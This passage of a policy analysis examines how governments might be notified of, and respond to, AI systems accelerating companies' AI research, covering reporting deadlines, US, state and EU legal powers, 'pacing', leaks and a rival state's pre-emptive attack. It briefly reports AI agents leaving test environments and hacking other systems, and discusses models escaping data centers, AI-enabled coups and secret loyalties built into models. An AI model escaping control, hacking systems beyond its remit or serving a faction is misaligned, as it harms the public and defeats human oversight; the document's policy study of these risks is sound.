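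Assuming a constant pace ignores how much more progress a company could make during the same delay as research speeds up. On the timetable above, a company would make a little over three months' worth of progress in the first quarter after full automation, and about a year and a half's worth in the last quarter before the pace reached tenfold. A reporting schedule that worked well at first could become nearly useless within 17 months, even if the law stayed the same.

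### How far a lead could grow in one quarter

Suppose a company that is three months ahead of its rival automates its research and tells nobody for a quarter. If the leader then moves at five times today's pace while the rival continues at today's pace, the leader makes 15 months of progress in that quarter and the rival makes three, so the lead grows from three months to 15.

Rivals would probably speed up too, because they are also automating their research. The table shows the lead after a quarter under three assumptions about the rival.

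| Rival's pace | Leader at twice today's pace | Leader at five times | Leader at ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's pace | 6 months | 15 months | 30 months |
| Half the leader's | 6 months | 10.5 months | 18 months |
| Same as the leader's | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |

The lead does not grow if both companies speed up equally. A government would therefore need reports from the rival as well as the leader, because a leader that has sped up fivefold could be three months ahead or 15, depending on the rival's pace.

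The rival might instead follow the same path three months later. It continues at today's pace for those three months, reaches the level at which the leader sped up, and then speeds up just as much. By then, a leader moving at five times today's pace is ahead by what would take 15 months at today's pace. The gap then stops growing as long as neither company gets any faster, and the rival needs only three months to reach the position the leader held when the rival sped up. How dangerous the lead is depends on what the leader can do with it in three months. If the leader's pace keeps rising, the gap keeps widening, which is why Ord expects self-improving AI to make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

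The rival might also lack the computing power to follow, or it might catch up by copying the leader. Copying is harder when the leader keeps its best model private, because outsiders cannot study the model's answers.

### How long governments take

Much of the government's work after receiving a notice takes longer than the reporting. The next table applies the same conversion to two of the proposals before Congress, H.R. 9477 and the SAFE AI Act. Its first row adds the developer's seven days to the 30 days that the Commerce Department might take to tell congressional leaders.

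| Step | Calendar time | Progress at twice today's pace | At five times | At ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A report reaches Congress under H.R. 9477 | 37 days | 2.4 months | 6 months | 1 year |
| Commerce writes rules under H.R. 9477 | 180 days | 1 year | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| Most SAFE AI Act measures start | 18 months | 3 years | 7.5 years | 15 years |

The periods of 180 days and 18 months run from the day a bill becomes law, so both could end before any company crossed a threshold if Congress legislated early enough. They become dangerous if Congress waits for a notice before it legislates. Suppose Congress passed both bills on the day a company fully automated its research. On the timetable above, Commerce would finish its rules when progress was about one and a half times as fast as today. The main SAFE AI Act measures would start after progress had passed ten times today's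 pace. If the pace had already doubled by the day of full automation, it would be more than five times today's before the Commerce rules were ready.

Shortening a reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours saves 12 days. Having the rules ready before a notice arrives saves up to 180 days. Legislators who want more time should therefore focus more on reducing the work left to do after a notice than on shortening the deadline.

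### If progress stays slow

Many researchers expect less dramatic change. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* argues that AI is getting better at many tasks at once instead of becoming superhuman at a few. On this view, models will become reliable at tasks they now rarely manage, but the software industry will keep working under largely the same constraints. IFP cites a simple METR forecast in which AI does more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. That would leave time for several rounds of ordinary lawmaking.

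The evidence for faster progress also covers a narrow range of skills. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration on three measures, but they mostly test programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. This is a good reason to doubt that all of AI will advance ten times as fast, but it is less reassuring about AI research, much of which is programming.

If the slow view is right, the deadlines in existing laws are adequate. With quarterly reports, the government would be at most three months behind a company's progress. It could write its rules after the first notice, and officials would have time to check the company's figures before acting.

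Other forecasters expect much less time. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from METR's study that AI has already sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7. They expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Their record is a reason to think this date could be too early or too late. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November.

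### Reporting before the threshold

These disagreements make it risky to set a single date for notifying a government. A rule that works in either case would require a first notice well before the threshold, while progress is still close to its usual pace. On the 17-month timetable, a notice sent when the pace had doubled would give the government about seven and a half months before the pace reached ten times the usual rate. OpenAI's speed test for its Critical threshold would give the government no time, because the pace would pass tenfold while the company was still confirming that it had reached fivefold.

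A company can give advance notice by reporting that it expects to cross a threshold within, for example, six months. Cotra reports that Anthropic published a warning of this kind for investors in early November, when it stated in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Officials would have learned much more from a confidential notice containing the same sentence and the figures behind it.

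Advance notices will sometimes be wrong, as the forecasters' miss in November suggests, so companies should have to update them. Measurements also go out of date, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve. Outside checks take time as well. Almost four months passed before METR's November review reported that Anthropic's models from mid-July had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. If progress is twice as fast as before, that delay covers what would have been more than seven months of progress at the old pace.

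The interval between reports could shrink as research speeds up. If lawmakers wanted each report to cover no more than three months of progress at today's pace, a company working at that pace would report quarterly. At twice the pace it would report about every six weeks, at five times every 18 days, and at ten times every nine days. Reports that frequent would have to be very short, perhaps only a few figures that the company already tracks. Officials would also need enough staff to read them.

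If a government starts planning its response only when the notice arrives, no reporting schedule can make up for the delay. Chan and colleagues argue that governments should prepare measures beforehand and activate them as evidence comes in, because legal and physical safeguards can take years to build. IFP makes a political case for doing the same. People who disagree about whether AI research will accelerate may still agree on what should happen if it does. Someone confident that limited computing power will hold progress back gives up little by accepting a rule that applies only if the pace increases fivefold, and the rule would be ready in time for those who expect that pace next year.

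## What could a government do once it has been told?

Suppose a US developer reports that a private model has made its AI research five times as fast. The model is secure and follows instructions, the company has broken no law, and it intends to keep using the model. Officials might want to test the model, limit how much research the model does, or stop the company from using it for a few months. Their options depend on who received the notice, and no American official currently has a clear power to stop a company from using its own model for research.

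### California and New York

Cal OES could read the notice, keep it confidential and perhaps pass it on. SB 53 gives the agency no power to pause a model or attach conditions to its use. The Attorney General can sue for penalties if a large developer breaks the act, but this company has reported truthfully and followed its framework.

Other California laws give officials broader powers. Under the state's unfair competition law, a judge can order a business to stop an unlawful or unfair practice, and Bonta is seeking an injunction in his suit against OpenAI. To use that law here, he would have to persuade the judge that faster research was itself unlawful or unfair. The governor can proclaim a state of emergency when disaster or extreme peril threatens people or property, and can then commandeer private property. That could conceivably include a data center from which a dangerous model was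 escaping. But even a large research lead has little in common with the fires and earthquakes that usually lead to such proclamations. So a judge or the governor could in principle shut down a model after a serious incident, but probably nobody in California could pause this one.

New York's act would also let the company keep operating the model as long as its disclosure statement was current. The most useful thing either state could do with the notice would be to send it to the federal government.

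### What Washington could do under existing law

The president has several older powers that might reach a developer, though Congress wrote none of them with automated research in mind.

Under the Defense Production Act, the president can make companies accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work, and can allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense. Biden's 2023 order relied on the act's power to collect information. A president might use the stronger powers to make a developer run urgent cyber defense work on its computers, which would leave fewer computers for automated research. An order to leave the computers idle would be much harder to defend in court, because the act is mainly meant to get the country more of what it needs. Most of the act expires unless Congress periodically renews it.

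The 1977 International Emergency Economic Powers Act allows the president to block transactions after declaring an emergency. The threat must come wholly or largely from abroad, and the transactions must involve a foreign interest in property. These conditions would cover a foreign state trying to buy the model, but probably not an American company's staff using an American company's model in Texas.

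Export controls come closer to letting the government stop a company's internal research. The Commerce Department can require a license to send controlled technology abroad, and it also treats giving that technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. If Commerce put export controls on the model's weights, the company might need licenses for many of its own researchers. But it could continue the work with citizens and permanent residents, and letting someone use a model may not count as giving them its weights. The controls that led Anthropic to suspend two models in mid-2026 would therefore be a clumsy way to stop internal research.

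As a customer, the government can also set conditions in contracts or refuse to buy. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon has tested the limits of this power. Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2-1 on September 25, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

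The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. But in August a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood as of mid-November.

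The appeals court's reasoning could apply to almost any developer, since all of them can change their own models. But the California ruling suggests that officials may not use a designation to punish a company for its views. Even a lawful designation would only reduce the company's business. Its researchers could go on using the private model, and a company expecting a large lead might accept losing the contracts.

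### Informal pressure

The Trump administration has relied on pressure more than on any of these statutes. ARI writes that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". On September 29 the White House announced an executive order and an accord with the industry. The vice president said the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

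A few days later the president announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the force told companies to report incidents and warned them that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

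The accord is not binding. On December 3, the task force's chairs and company leaders set deadlines for four of its central goals, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). One goal is for the companies to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX also set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

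Auditors could help officials check the figures in a notice. If the company then refused to slow down, officials could not enforce a nonbinding accord and would need some other legal power. The FTC enforces consumer protection and competition law, but US competition law does not forbid a lead that a company gains by building a better product. The administration's strongest power over the company is to delay its next release. A delay would matter a great deal to a company that needs revenue from new models, but much less to one that can support itself for a year with last year's products while its private model does research.

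### Reports that officials may not use against the sender

H.R. 9477, the House bill that names research automation, would send the notice to the secretary of commerce but limit its use. No one could use the notice, or material the company created solely to prepare it, as evidence in a civil, criminal or administrative case against the company. Federal, state and local governments could not use the information in it to regulate the company or bring an enforcement action, and the information would be exempt from freedom of information laws.

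These restrictions have three exceptions. Federal agencies could still use a report to respond to, mitigate or prevent a risk to national security or public safety. Commerce could use it to enforce the reporting duty. And the company would remain liable for any conduct that someone could prove with information obtained independently of the report.

The case for such protection is strongest when the government depends on the company for its facts, as it does with automated AI research. A company with ambiguous test results has to decide whether to report them. If the report could later be used against it in a lawsuit, its lawyers would advise it to write as little as possible, or to conclude that the results did not meet the definition. Under the bill, an honest report could not be used as evidence against the company, and failing to report could cost it up to $2 million a day, so it would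 have a good reason to report its doubts.

If the notice is protected, officials may learn something they cannot use. Suppose it reveals that the company had been telling customers that AI barely sped up its research. A state attorney general who suspected deception could not rely on the notice and would have to get the same facts another way, for example by demanding the company's ordinary test records. The company could then argue that the investigation grew out of the protected notice. Prosecutors who compel a witness to testify under immunity face a similar problem, because they must then show that their other evidence came from an independent source.

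The 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks has a similar ban, but limits it to information the government obtained "solely" through the report. H.R. 9477 omits that word from its ban on regulation. Adding it would make clear that a company cannot shield a fact from every regulator by including it in a notice.

The exception for national security and public safety may matter more than the ban. The bill requires a report on research automation only when the company sees serious implications for security or safety, so almost any such report would describe something a federal agency could call a risk. The agency could then use the report, which makes the bill's protection weaker for research automation than it first appears. A careful company would know this before filing.

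The exception would not clearly apply to state bodies such as Cal OES or DIGIT, because the bill takes its definition of "agency" from a federal statute that covers only federal bodies. If Commerce passed the notice to California, the state might be unable to use it to regulate the company even in an emergency, when a federal agency could.

The exception also creates no new power. It only keeps the restrictions from limiting the use of information to deal with a risk. Commerce could require corrective action or ask the attorney general to seek an injunction, but only to enforce the reporting duty. Once the company had filed a complete and timely report, Commerce would have to act under some other law, most likely its own export controls. Commerce could also pass the report to intelligence and law enforcement agencies, which would face the same restrictions.

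ARI proposes narrower protection, under which a developer would never face a penalty "for a truthful disclosure alone". Officials could still use a filing to order an examination, tighten the company's reporting duties, check whether it was following its framework, or revise the national standards. This seems better for a notice about research automation, because it removes the main reason for concealment while leaving the government able to respond.

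### Powers to stop a model

Several proposals would let officials stop a model, but most of them require a danger that is already close. In July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, members of both parties introduced a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order the shutdown of systems it considered capable of causing "catastrophic harm". The bill would cover the company's research model only if that phrase included the harm a successor might do.

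Anthropic has circulated a draft bill with a much higher bar. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), a judge in Washington could prohibit the release or use of a model only if it posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. These figures resemble SB 53's, but the draft also requires the threat to be imminent, so it would not cover a model that might help build a dangerous successor next year.

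Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft bill could make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model than it is today. That is plausible, since the administration already delays releases without meeting any published standard. But under the current practice, companies cannot know in advance what will lead to a delay, and an administration that cared less about safety could stop delaying releases.

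ARI's blueprint aims to let the government act quickly while guarding against abuse. A few senior officials named in the law, advised by technical staff, could order a company to halt a model's development, internal use or release, or to adopt specific safeguards. The order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If it did, the order would stay in force during a fast-tracked review, but would lapse if the court did not rule within a fixed period. To uphold the order, the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The losing side could appeal.

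This would work well against a model that was hacking into hospitals. For the company in the example, officials could issue the order and, three days later, have only a graph of faster progress to show a judge. ARI's ordinary rules might be more useful. They would require each company to state in its framework the conditions under which it would stop development, including conditions for automated research. Officials could then hold the company to a limit it had accepted before it had a lead to protect.

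### Limits on the speed of progress

Hashim and colleagues describe Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act as the least prescriptive of the three broader measures before Congress. Schiff's MONITOR Act would turn the administration's present practice into a formal license for releases. Both bills would rely on independent organizations for testing.

The SAFE AI Act is the only one written with accelerating research in mind. It would let CAISI require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. CAISI could also require specified levels of "meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. CAISI could use these powers even if a company had not hurt anyone and was not about to.

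CAISI would struggle to enforce a limit on growth because the pace of progress is hard to measure. METR's October estimate for Anthropic, for example, was too uncertain to show whether the company would have broken a limit of twice the earlier pace.

Inputs are easier to count. CAISI might limit automated researchers to 20% of a company's research computing, and inspectors could check this against the company's records. But more efficient software lets the same machines run more researchers. If efficiency doubled, CAISI would have to cut the limit to 10% to keep the automated workforce the same size. It would need regular reports for as long as the limit lasted.

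The bill's 18-month delay would not apply to the secretary of commerce's emergency powers to halt models. Rep. Sara Jacobs, quoted by her office, says the emergency authority is for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". It therefore does not suit a secure and obedient model, and the power that does would take effect only after the delay.

The table applies each proposal to the company in the example.

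| Proposal | Main power | Main condition | Could it slow this company's research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| House "kill switch" bill | Homeland Security orders a shutdown | The system could cause catastrophic harm | Only on a broad reading of "harm" |
| Anthropic's draft | A judge bars release or use | An imminent threat of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage | Very unlikely |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | The government blocks a model | The model is dangerous | Doubtful |
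| MONITOR Act | The government refuses a license | The company wants to release the model | Not while the model stays private |
| SAFE AI Act | Emergency halts; later, limits on growth and required oversight | Immediate danger for a halt; none reported for the limits | Yes, once the later powers start |
| ARI blueprint | A 72-hour order that a court can extend | Present or imminent severe harm | Not by emergency order; perhaps through the company's own framework |

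### What the EU could do

The AI Office has stronger formal powers than any American body. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, acting through the office, has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their access to the market. It can also fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). The maximum fine for a company with €40 billion in turnover would be €1.2 billion, compared with $1 million for a violation in California.

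The AI Act also allows the Commission to require safeguards if an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. The act's definition of systemic risk includes foreseeable harm to public security or to society as a whole. A company's destabilizing lead fits that definition much better than it fits California's list of disasters. The Commission might therefore be able to require outside monitoring of the research model, or a limit on its use.

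All of this applies only if the act covers a model that the company never sells, and no court has decided whether it does. Restricting market access would also do little to a model that is not on the market. The Commission could still put pressure on the company through the products the company sells in Europe, but only if it found that those products, or the company's reports about them, broke the rules.

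The first cases may soon show how the Commission interprets its powers. On December 4, Reuters reported, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had left test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) says some lawyers believe the act's research exemption covers such testing. If the Commission rejects that argument, it will find it easier to investigate internal research as well; otherwise, a company could try to claim the same exemption for much of its automated research.

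### Who would do the work?

Before using any of these powers, officials would need staff who could understand the notice. In the United States, most proposals give that job to CAISI. IFP recommends a staff of 184 and at least $84 million a year, and expects that managing a response to automated research would take substantially more. It notes that the America First Policy Institute, another think tank, has suggested $50 million to $100 million. In fiscal year 2024, Congress set aside up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute.

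The recommended budget comes to about $456,000 per employee, which has to cover salaries, computing and everything else. OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day in August. If all 184 CAISI employees used $600 worth a day for 250 working days, it would cost about $28 million, a third of the budget, not including the cost of testing models.

Checking notices would take only part of that staff. METR's study of Anthropic took about two and a half people eleven weeks, so repeating it every quarter at five companies would occupy roughly a dozen. But CAISI would also have to test new models for biological and cyber dangers, write standards and, under the SAFE AI Act, provide staff for teams inside the companies and set limits on growth. The Institute for Security and Technology likewise argues that the requirement in OpenAI's blueprint to test models before release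 would bind companies only as far as CAISI could keep up with the releases.

Private auditors could do some of the work. The institute doubts that it is best to build a new industry of assessors while there are only about five frontier companies, since government testers might be faster and more independent. ARI would start with government examiners and add accredited private ones only after the regulator had certified that there were enough of them. Even then, the government would do some of the examinations in every field to keep the skill needed to check private work.

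IFP considers CAISI's independence more important than its size. It wants the agency to have direct access to a senior White House or cabinet official, and the Commerce Department to lead on frontier AI. The president instead put the intelligence director and the FTC chairman in charge of his task force. If CAISI concluded that a company had crossed a threshold, it could explain what the figures meant, but its warning might have to go through Commerce before reaching the people who have the president's attention.

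### Pacing as a response

A government with the necessary powers and staff would still have to decide what to ask of the company. Stopping the model altogether would also stop any useful work it was doing. "Pacing" is supposed to be an option between stopping it and doing nothing.

Under IFP's plan, a company that crossed a threshold would shift resources from the riskiest research to safety work, defenses against new threats or wider use of existing AI. CAISI would write guidelines in advance that set the thresholds, the human oversight that automated research requires, and the share of resources that should go to safety. IFP does not think such a shift is justified yet. It thinks the guidelines would be useful mainly because they would make officials and companies plan what to do after a sudden jump in capabilities.

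Suppose the company is using 35% of its research computing to run automated researchers. A pause would cut this share to zero. A pacing plan might cut it to 15% and move the other 20 percentage points to safety tests and customer services. Under that plan, the company would keep its machines and revenue, and its models might still improve faster than they do today.

Chan and colleagues describe other ways to slow research. Governments could limit how much capabilities may rise within a given period, or allow further use of a model only with safeguards such as monitoring of the automated research. They could also arrange with data center operators to pause particular research jobs while leaving other computing alone. In the example, officials could then suspend the training of the company's next model without cutting off its customers. Chan and colleagues warn, however, that a badly designed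 power could let a government slow every company except one it favored.

Pacing has serious weaknesses, and its advocates acknowledge several of them. IFP says a decision to slow down should not be taken lightly, because it could delay new medicines and economic growth. Its plan is also vague about incentives. A tax break or a government contract might persuade a company with a small lead to slow down, but one that expected to pull far ahead of its rivals would need a much stronger reason.

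It may also be hard to tell which research is risky. Automated researchers who make a model easier to supervise might also make it more useful, so a company could label the same project as safety work or as ordinary development. Moving computers to customer services raises revenue, which the company could spend on more computers for research. A plan that set only the percentage of computers for each use could therefore still lead to more automated research a year later.

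The most difficult objection to answer is that if only American companies slow down, Chinese ones may catch up. Fist, Khan and colleagues say in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of the IFP report, that countries would need technology to check how each other's computers were being used without revealing secrets. Possible methods include chips that report what they are running and power meters that show what kind of work a data center is doing. None of these is mature, and by some optimistic counts barely 50 people in the world are working on them. They warn that without better verification, "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing, because governments would have no way to allow safe uses of computing while limiting dangerous ones.

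Limits are technically easier to enforce within one country. IFP thinks the United States might be able to enforce them on its own companies with today's technology, by relying on the threat of legal action. Congress would first have to pass a law that made this threat credible against a company that has reported truthfully and harmed nobody.

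## Could notifying a government create new dangers?

A government with the power to slow a company's research could also exploit that research. News of the company's lead might reach thieves and competitors, alarm a rival state, or reach one government and no others. Legislators can reduce each of these dangers, but some of the remedies conflict. For example, telling more people makes it harder for one leader to abuse the information but makes a leak more likely.

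### A leader who wants the advantage

Suppose a president learns in confidence that a company's private model has made its research five times as fast, and almost nobody else outside the company knows. The president could demand safeguards, or could offer the company contracts, computing power and lenient regulation in return for exclusive early use of its models.

The president could also hold back every company except a favored one, the abuse that Chan and colleagues warn of. Notices would make this easier because officials would learn from them which company was ahead and by how much. The US administration might not need a new law to do this, since it could use its informal pressure over releases to delay competitors' products while leaving the favored company's private research alone.

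Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a worse outcome in *AI-enabled coups* (2025), in which a leader or small group uses AI to seize power. Seizing power illegally used to require the help of many soldiers, police officers and officials, who could refuse. A leader with AI systems that did their work would need far fewer people. The three authors worry about systems that are loyal to a leader instead of the law, secret loyalties that an insider builds into a model, and a small group with exclusive access to abilities that would help it plan and carry out a coup. Chan and colleagues add that someone with secret access to a frontier model could use it to persuade key decision-makers.

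The president would learn from a notice where to find such a model, but would not receive the model itself. Governments sometimes treat a company's best models as national assets. In June 2026 the Trump administration temporarily barred foreigners from Anthropic's most powerful models on national security grounds. The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026) reports that this fueled fears that the United States would tightly control access to the technology.

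Keeping the government uninformed would not remove the danger, because a company's executives could also abuse exclusive access. Charnock and colleagues cite insiders' misuse of powerful internal models as one reason for more disclosure. If the executives share the secret with only one political leader, that may be more dangerous than either alternative, because the leader could protect them from investigation. The best reply to the objection is therefore to tell more people, starting with legislators from more than one party.

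Legislators could compare how officials treat different companies. If two developers each reported that AI had doubled their pace and officials restricted only one, an opposition member could ask why. H.R. 9477 would guarantee notice to ten members of Congress only in limited circumstances. A law designed to guard against this danger would send every notice that a developer had crossed a threshold to the legislators and the executive on the same day, so that no official could withhold it.

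Secrecy rules can make notifying legislators nearly worthless. In 2003 Jay Rockefeller, one of the few senators who knew about a secret US surveillance program, wrote to the vice president that he could not fully evaluate it because he could not consult staff or lawyers. A legislator notified under such rules about research automation would have the same difficulty, and few legislators could interpret the figures in the notice alone. They would need at least a few technical advisers with security clearance.

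A short public summary would also help. It could report that a developer had crossed the threshold, when it happened, and what officials were doing about it. The president could still offer the company a secret deal, but journalists, courts and competitors would know enough to ask questions.

None of this would stop a leader who already controlled a powerful model and was willing to break the law. To address that risk, Chan and colleagues suggest limiting how governments use AI. Officials could publish key information about the systems they use, require those systems to follow the law, and buy AI tools that help the branches of government check each other.

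### Leaks, theft and a faster race

Charnock and colleagues point out that leaked details of a company's computing power and models could reveal its research strategy, including a large training run long before the resulting model is released. Leaked descriptions of its safeguards could help an attacker get around them, or even a misaligned model (one that pursues goals its developer did not intend). Knowing only that a company has crossed a threshold would be much less useful to a thief, although it would suggest which company to target.

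The same fact could still push competitors to automate faster, as Charnock and colleagues fear. How much faster is unclear, since companies are already racing and publish a good deal. OpenAI announced its High rating for self-improvement, and Anthropic told investors that it might imminently meet its own threshold. Competitors would learn little from a leaked notice that only repeated this information, but much more from one showing that research was running at five times its old pace. Governments also most need to be notified when research speeds up that much.

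Charnock and colleagues suggest two precautions besides reserving sensitive details for regulators and trusted outsiders. One is to publish proportions or broad summaries instead of raw amounts. For instance, if a company ran automated researchers on 350,000 of its million chips, it could publish "35%" without revealing how many chips it had. The other is to delay publication briefly, so that regulators learn how an internal model is related to the company's other models before the public does.

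A delay hides more progress as research speeds up, so a law could shorten the delay as the reported pace rises. But a shorter delay would give less protection just when competitors had the most reason to react.

Rough arithmetic suggests that telling a few legislators would add only moderately to the risk of a leak, because many people inside the company already know. At least 200 Anthropic employees see the company's full Risk Reports. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking a given secret, and they acted independently, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18%. Adding ten legislators, each ten times as likely to leak, would raise this to about 26%. These probabilities are invented, and the legislators' advisers would add to the risk, but the secret could well leak even if the company told no outsiders.

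Theft of the notices from a government is a more serious worry than gossip about them. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen records on about 21.5 million people from its personnel office. A single database of detailed notices from every frontier developer would be an attractive target for foreign spies. Officials could limit the damage by collecting figures on pace, autonomy and computing shares and leaving training methods and model weights with the companies. Inspectors who needed to see more could do so at the companies' offices.

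The company would also need better security by the time it sent the notice. IFP wants the military, intelligence agencies and CAISI to agree on guidelines for protecting model weights from theft and to test them in a government facility. The guidelines would be useful even if no notice leaked, since a spy might discover the model another way.

### Would a rival strike first?

A notice that reached a foreign rival might speed up the race and also prompt the rival to try to stop the AI project. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that no major power would accept another gaining a decisive lead in AI. If the leading state kept control of a vastly superior AI, its rivals could end up at its mercy, and if it lost control, they could be harmed too. Either way, they would have reason to act before the project succeeded.

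Rival states could begin with espionage and covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run. If that failed, they could launch open cyberattacks on data centers or the power plants that supply them, and finally bomb the data centers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each state holds back from a bid for dominance because it expects the others to wreck the attempt.

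Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that this kind of deterrence works only if states can see what their rivals are doing. Spies and satellites can find chips and data centers much more easily than a better training method. A state might therefore miss a real breakthrough, or attack because it wrongly believed a rival had made one. Sabotage might also delay a developer only briefly if it kept copies of its model in several places. An attack on a nuclear power's data centers could lead to a much larger war.

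Arnold's criticism complicates the objection to notification, because a rival that knows little may be more dangerous than one that knows the truth. Suppose a rival government would attack if it thought there was more than a 25% chance that the leader's research was running five times as fast. If it puts the chance at 10%, it won't attack without a notice, but a completely reliable notice would have a 10% chance of confirming that speed and provoking an attack. If it puts the chance at 30%, it will attack without a notice, and a completely reliable one would have a 70% chance of preventing the attack by ruling out that speed.

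The example suggests that sharing information is riskier while rivals are calm and more useful once they are alarmed. But it assumes the rival believes what it hears. A government whose developer had sped up fivefold would have a motive to report nothing unusual, so a rival would tend to believe an alarming notice and doubt a reassuring one. Technology for verifying how another country uses its computers would make reassurance more credible, but it is still immature.

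A confidential report to the home government is less provocative than a message to a rival, though spies might discover either. IFP recommends that US intelligence agencies collect more information on foreign AI development and find ways to monitor foreign computing power without other countries' cooperation. China presumably has similar ambitions. American officials should therefore assume that China might learn that a company has crossed the threshold, and prepare an explanation of what the company was doing and what limits applied to it.

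Chan and colleagues recommend that countries clarify whether and how they would try to deter a large expansion of automated research. A clear position could keep a state from accidentally crossing a rival's red line, but it could also commit a government to a threat it would rather not carry out. Chan and colleagues also suggest war games that simulate an intelligence explosion, which would let officials practice responding to an uncertain report.

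### What would other governments learn?

A duty to tell only the home government would leave most other countries dependent on what the US government chose to share. The Medicare breach showed that even a direct victim may wait a long time to be told. At their June summit, the G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced US models, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. Access would help those countries defend themselves, but they would also need to know when an unreleased model was far more capable than the ones they were using.

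The United States and China have agreed to a channel that could carry such a warning. On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the talks left out controls on chip exports. Five days later, after President Xi Jinping's state visit, the White House announced a bilateral channel for incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

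Neither government explained what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was also unclear what each side would tell the other. The American proposal covered incidents that threatened national security, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. That would surely include a model that escaped and attacked a power grid, but it might not include a secure model that made a company's research five times as fast, for much the same reason that the incident reports in California and New York don't cover such a model.

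*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which use different terms. The White House said both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence", but the Chinese announcement refers to "AI" throughout. The difference is trivial in itself, but the two countries would need to agree much more closely on terms before either could tell the other that a developer had crossed a research automation threshold.

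Bessent said on November 10 that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements left unclear who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that month, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

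Neither country has an obvious reason to use the channel to announce that its developer is pulling ahead. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, welcomed dialogue but said it must not "drift toward global governance". The channel seems better suited to reporting accidents, since both countries benefit if a warning about a runaway model arrives in time.

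Other countries have asked for something broader. On September 21 the President of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), endorsed by the president of the European Commission and by leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore. The signatories want governments to share reports of serious safety incidents. They also ask United Nations members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

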